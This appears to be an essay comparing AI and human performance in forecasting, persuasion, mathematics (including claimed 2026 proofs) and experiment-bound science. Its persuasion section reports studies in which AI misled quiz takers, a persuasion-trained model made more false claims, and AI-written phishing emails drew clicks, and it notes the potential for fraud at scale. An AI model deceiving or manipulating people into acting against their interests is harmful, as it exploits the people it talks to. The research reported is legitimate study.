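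AI seems to have caught up with superforecasters four months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the best system, by the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. Across all questions, Cassi's system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute warns that it last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it is comparing people and machines that answered different questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

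Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this was a contest against people who had stopped competing two years earlier. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment also complains that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike those that governments and companies need to answer. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but these are reasonable criticisms.

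Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, which ForecastBench shows them for half of its questions. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 sets of forecasts, found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the prices. None was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of comparisons, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison was fair to the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. But people and machines that start from the same price will tend to get similar scores. On half of the market questions, the price was also already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for skill.

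The forecasting site Metaculus runs a better comparison, because its professional forecasters answer new questions in every round. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI systems, or bots. To score a question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean if the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance.

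| Round | Bots' average score | Professionals' equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 56.0% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59.7% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 61.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% |

The professionals won every round, but in 2026 their lead over the bots nearly disappeared. It was not statistically significant in the spring (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*) or in the summer, the latest round, whose results were published on 1 December (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the summer's individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

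Some forecasters have changed their minds. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions a year earlier but are close now. AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition that August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those systems.

AI is probably weaker at some other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes one such kind, conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted think it is still behind top superforecasters.

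So far, then, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held. AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not clearly overtaken them.

### Why a tie cannot reveal a ceiling

When AI matches human performance, its scores look the same whether human performance is at the limit or AI is passing the human level as it continues to improve.

In chess, the best people and the best machines were closely matched for seven years, which left it unclear whether both were near perfect play. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997, scoring 6½ points to its 5½ over the two matches. In 2002 the new champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz, and in 2003 Kasparov drew two matches with other programs. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006, and programs have improved by hundreds of rating points since then, so neither the people nor the machines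 had been near perfect play.

Only later results can show which of the two explanations is right for forecasting. If AI scores keep improving on the same kinds of question, human forecasters were not at the limit. If scores stay level for years while the systems improve at other tasks, it becomes more likely that they were, though the systems might also be relying too heavily on human forecasts and market prices.

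Small improvements will be hard to detect. On the 99 questions Metaculus used in the spring, the margin of error was about 3.6 points. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

Some evidence suggests that current forecasts can still be improved. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports a forecasting company founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Results like this would be very unlikely if market prices were already as accurate as possible. Alexander believes the founder, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. This also suggests that the market's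 prices could have been more accurate, but the comparison covers only 16 races, and Good Judgment did the scoring itself.

Forecasts of AI progress are a clearer case. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and AI was soon central to solving one. A single surprise like this could be chance. But Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and a better forecaster could correct an error that is always in the same direction.

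### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They stress that people must lose something by complying. In one set of Google DeepMind tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity willingly.

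Most research on persuasion measures opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. The largest such study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, involved about 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it considerably more persuasive, mostly because it included more factual claims in its answers. More of those claims were also false. So the ordinary versions of those models had not reached the limit of persuasiveness, but the study provides little evidence about how easily a machine could talk people into harming themselves.

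Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a study in 2025 that came closer to that question. Participants took a quiz with a bonus for correct answers while a person or an AI tried to influence them, sometimes towards wrong answers. The human persuaders could earn money for succeeding. The AI succeeded about 68% of the time and the people about 60%, and participants misled by the AI earned less. But the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, not professional salespeople or fraudsters, and the participants had only a small bonus to lose.

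A 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues did include experts. They sent 101 volunteers emails designed to make them click a link, as criminals do to steal passwords. Emails written by human experts and emails generated automatically by AI each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could have been quite different. Even an exact tie would be as ambiguous as the tie in forecasting.

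Nobody has published a good high-stakes test of machine persuasion, because it would be unethical to test whether a machine can talk people out of their savings. Human fraudsters sometimes manage this, so the limit on persuasion is well above zero, but most people who receive a fraudulent message ignore it. Even if a machine were no more persuasive than a skilled fraudster in any one conversation, it might do far more damage because it could hold millions of conversations at once.

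### Mathematics in 2026

There is now little doubt that human performance in mathematics was below the limit, because in 2026 AI solved problems that the best mathematicians had worked on for decades or longer.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. Erdős had found good arrangements based on a square grid and suspected that nothing could do much better. The disproof means that much better arrangements exist, so experts had misjudged the limit, as they had with the two bishops in chess.

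In July a mathematician using Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, showing that it is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns formulas that move the points of a space using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a formula scales all volumes by the same nonzero factor, another formula of the same type can reverse it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. People could have checked it at any time in those 87 years, but nobody had thought of it.

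The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. This implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

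On 12 August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann Hypothesis but could not prove the hypothesis itself. A hundred days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs checked the proof.

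The proof also shows that being able to understand something in principle can mean little in practice. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. Deutsch could reply that mathematicians will find a shorter version, and Alpöge expects them to. But if a short proof exists, the best mathematicians in the world missed it for 167 years, which is also evidence that human performance is not close to the limit.

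Claude's advantage may have been mostly speed and memory. Torres quotes a number theorist who described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, more than one person could easily master. That fits Deutsch's view of how minds can differ. It also shows that differences in speed and memory can be enough to solve a problem no one had been able to solve.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected machines to far outperform people, as they do in chess, at only a few real-world tasks. Research mathematics now seems to be one of them, even though it doesn't need quick reactions. Narayanan and Kapoor could still count the Riemann proof as a success for a person using AI, since Alpöge guided the work for months and Claude moved ahead of him only near the end. That description fits OpenAI's October results less well. Torres says that most of the more than 370 results came from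 a single prompt, so people contributed little beyond choosing the problems.

All these results are measured against every mathematician who has ever tried the problems, so they are stronger evidence than a victory over a few experts. They do not show how far the limit is above human performance, because nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are. Mathematics also suits computers unusually well, because a program can check a proof without waiting for events in the outside world.

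### When thinking has to wait for experiments

Most sciences do have to wait for experiments. Kelly argues that physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations help, but they can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and scientists need real experiments to find out whether the omission matters.

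Narayanan and Kapoor add that experiments on people and institutions can harm society, so societies will not let AI companies run as many as they like. They compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

The benefit of better thinking depends on how many experiments it makes unnecessary. Suppose a project takes ten years, with two spent thinking and eight spent on four equal rounds of experiments. A mind that thought instantly but made the same choices would still need eight years. But if the first three rounds tested ideas that turned out to be wrong, an equally fast mind that chose the right idea first would need only two. Kelly accepts that AI could speed up science by picking out the most promising experiments, and objects only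 to the idea that it could make discoveries instantly.

AlphaFold shows that existing data can contain more information than people have managed to extract. Finding the shape of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had already worked out, and it can predict many others in minutes, often almost as accurately as an experiment. But it needed those earlier experiments, and few areas of biology have so much consistent data.

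About 90% of the drugs that companies test on people never reach the market. Some of these failures must be impossible to predict for now, because nobody has the necessary data yet. Others may be predictable from existing evidence that no single person has put together. Researchers could test this by asking AI systems and human experts to predict the results of new trials, then waiting several years to see who was right.
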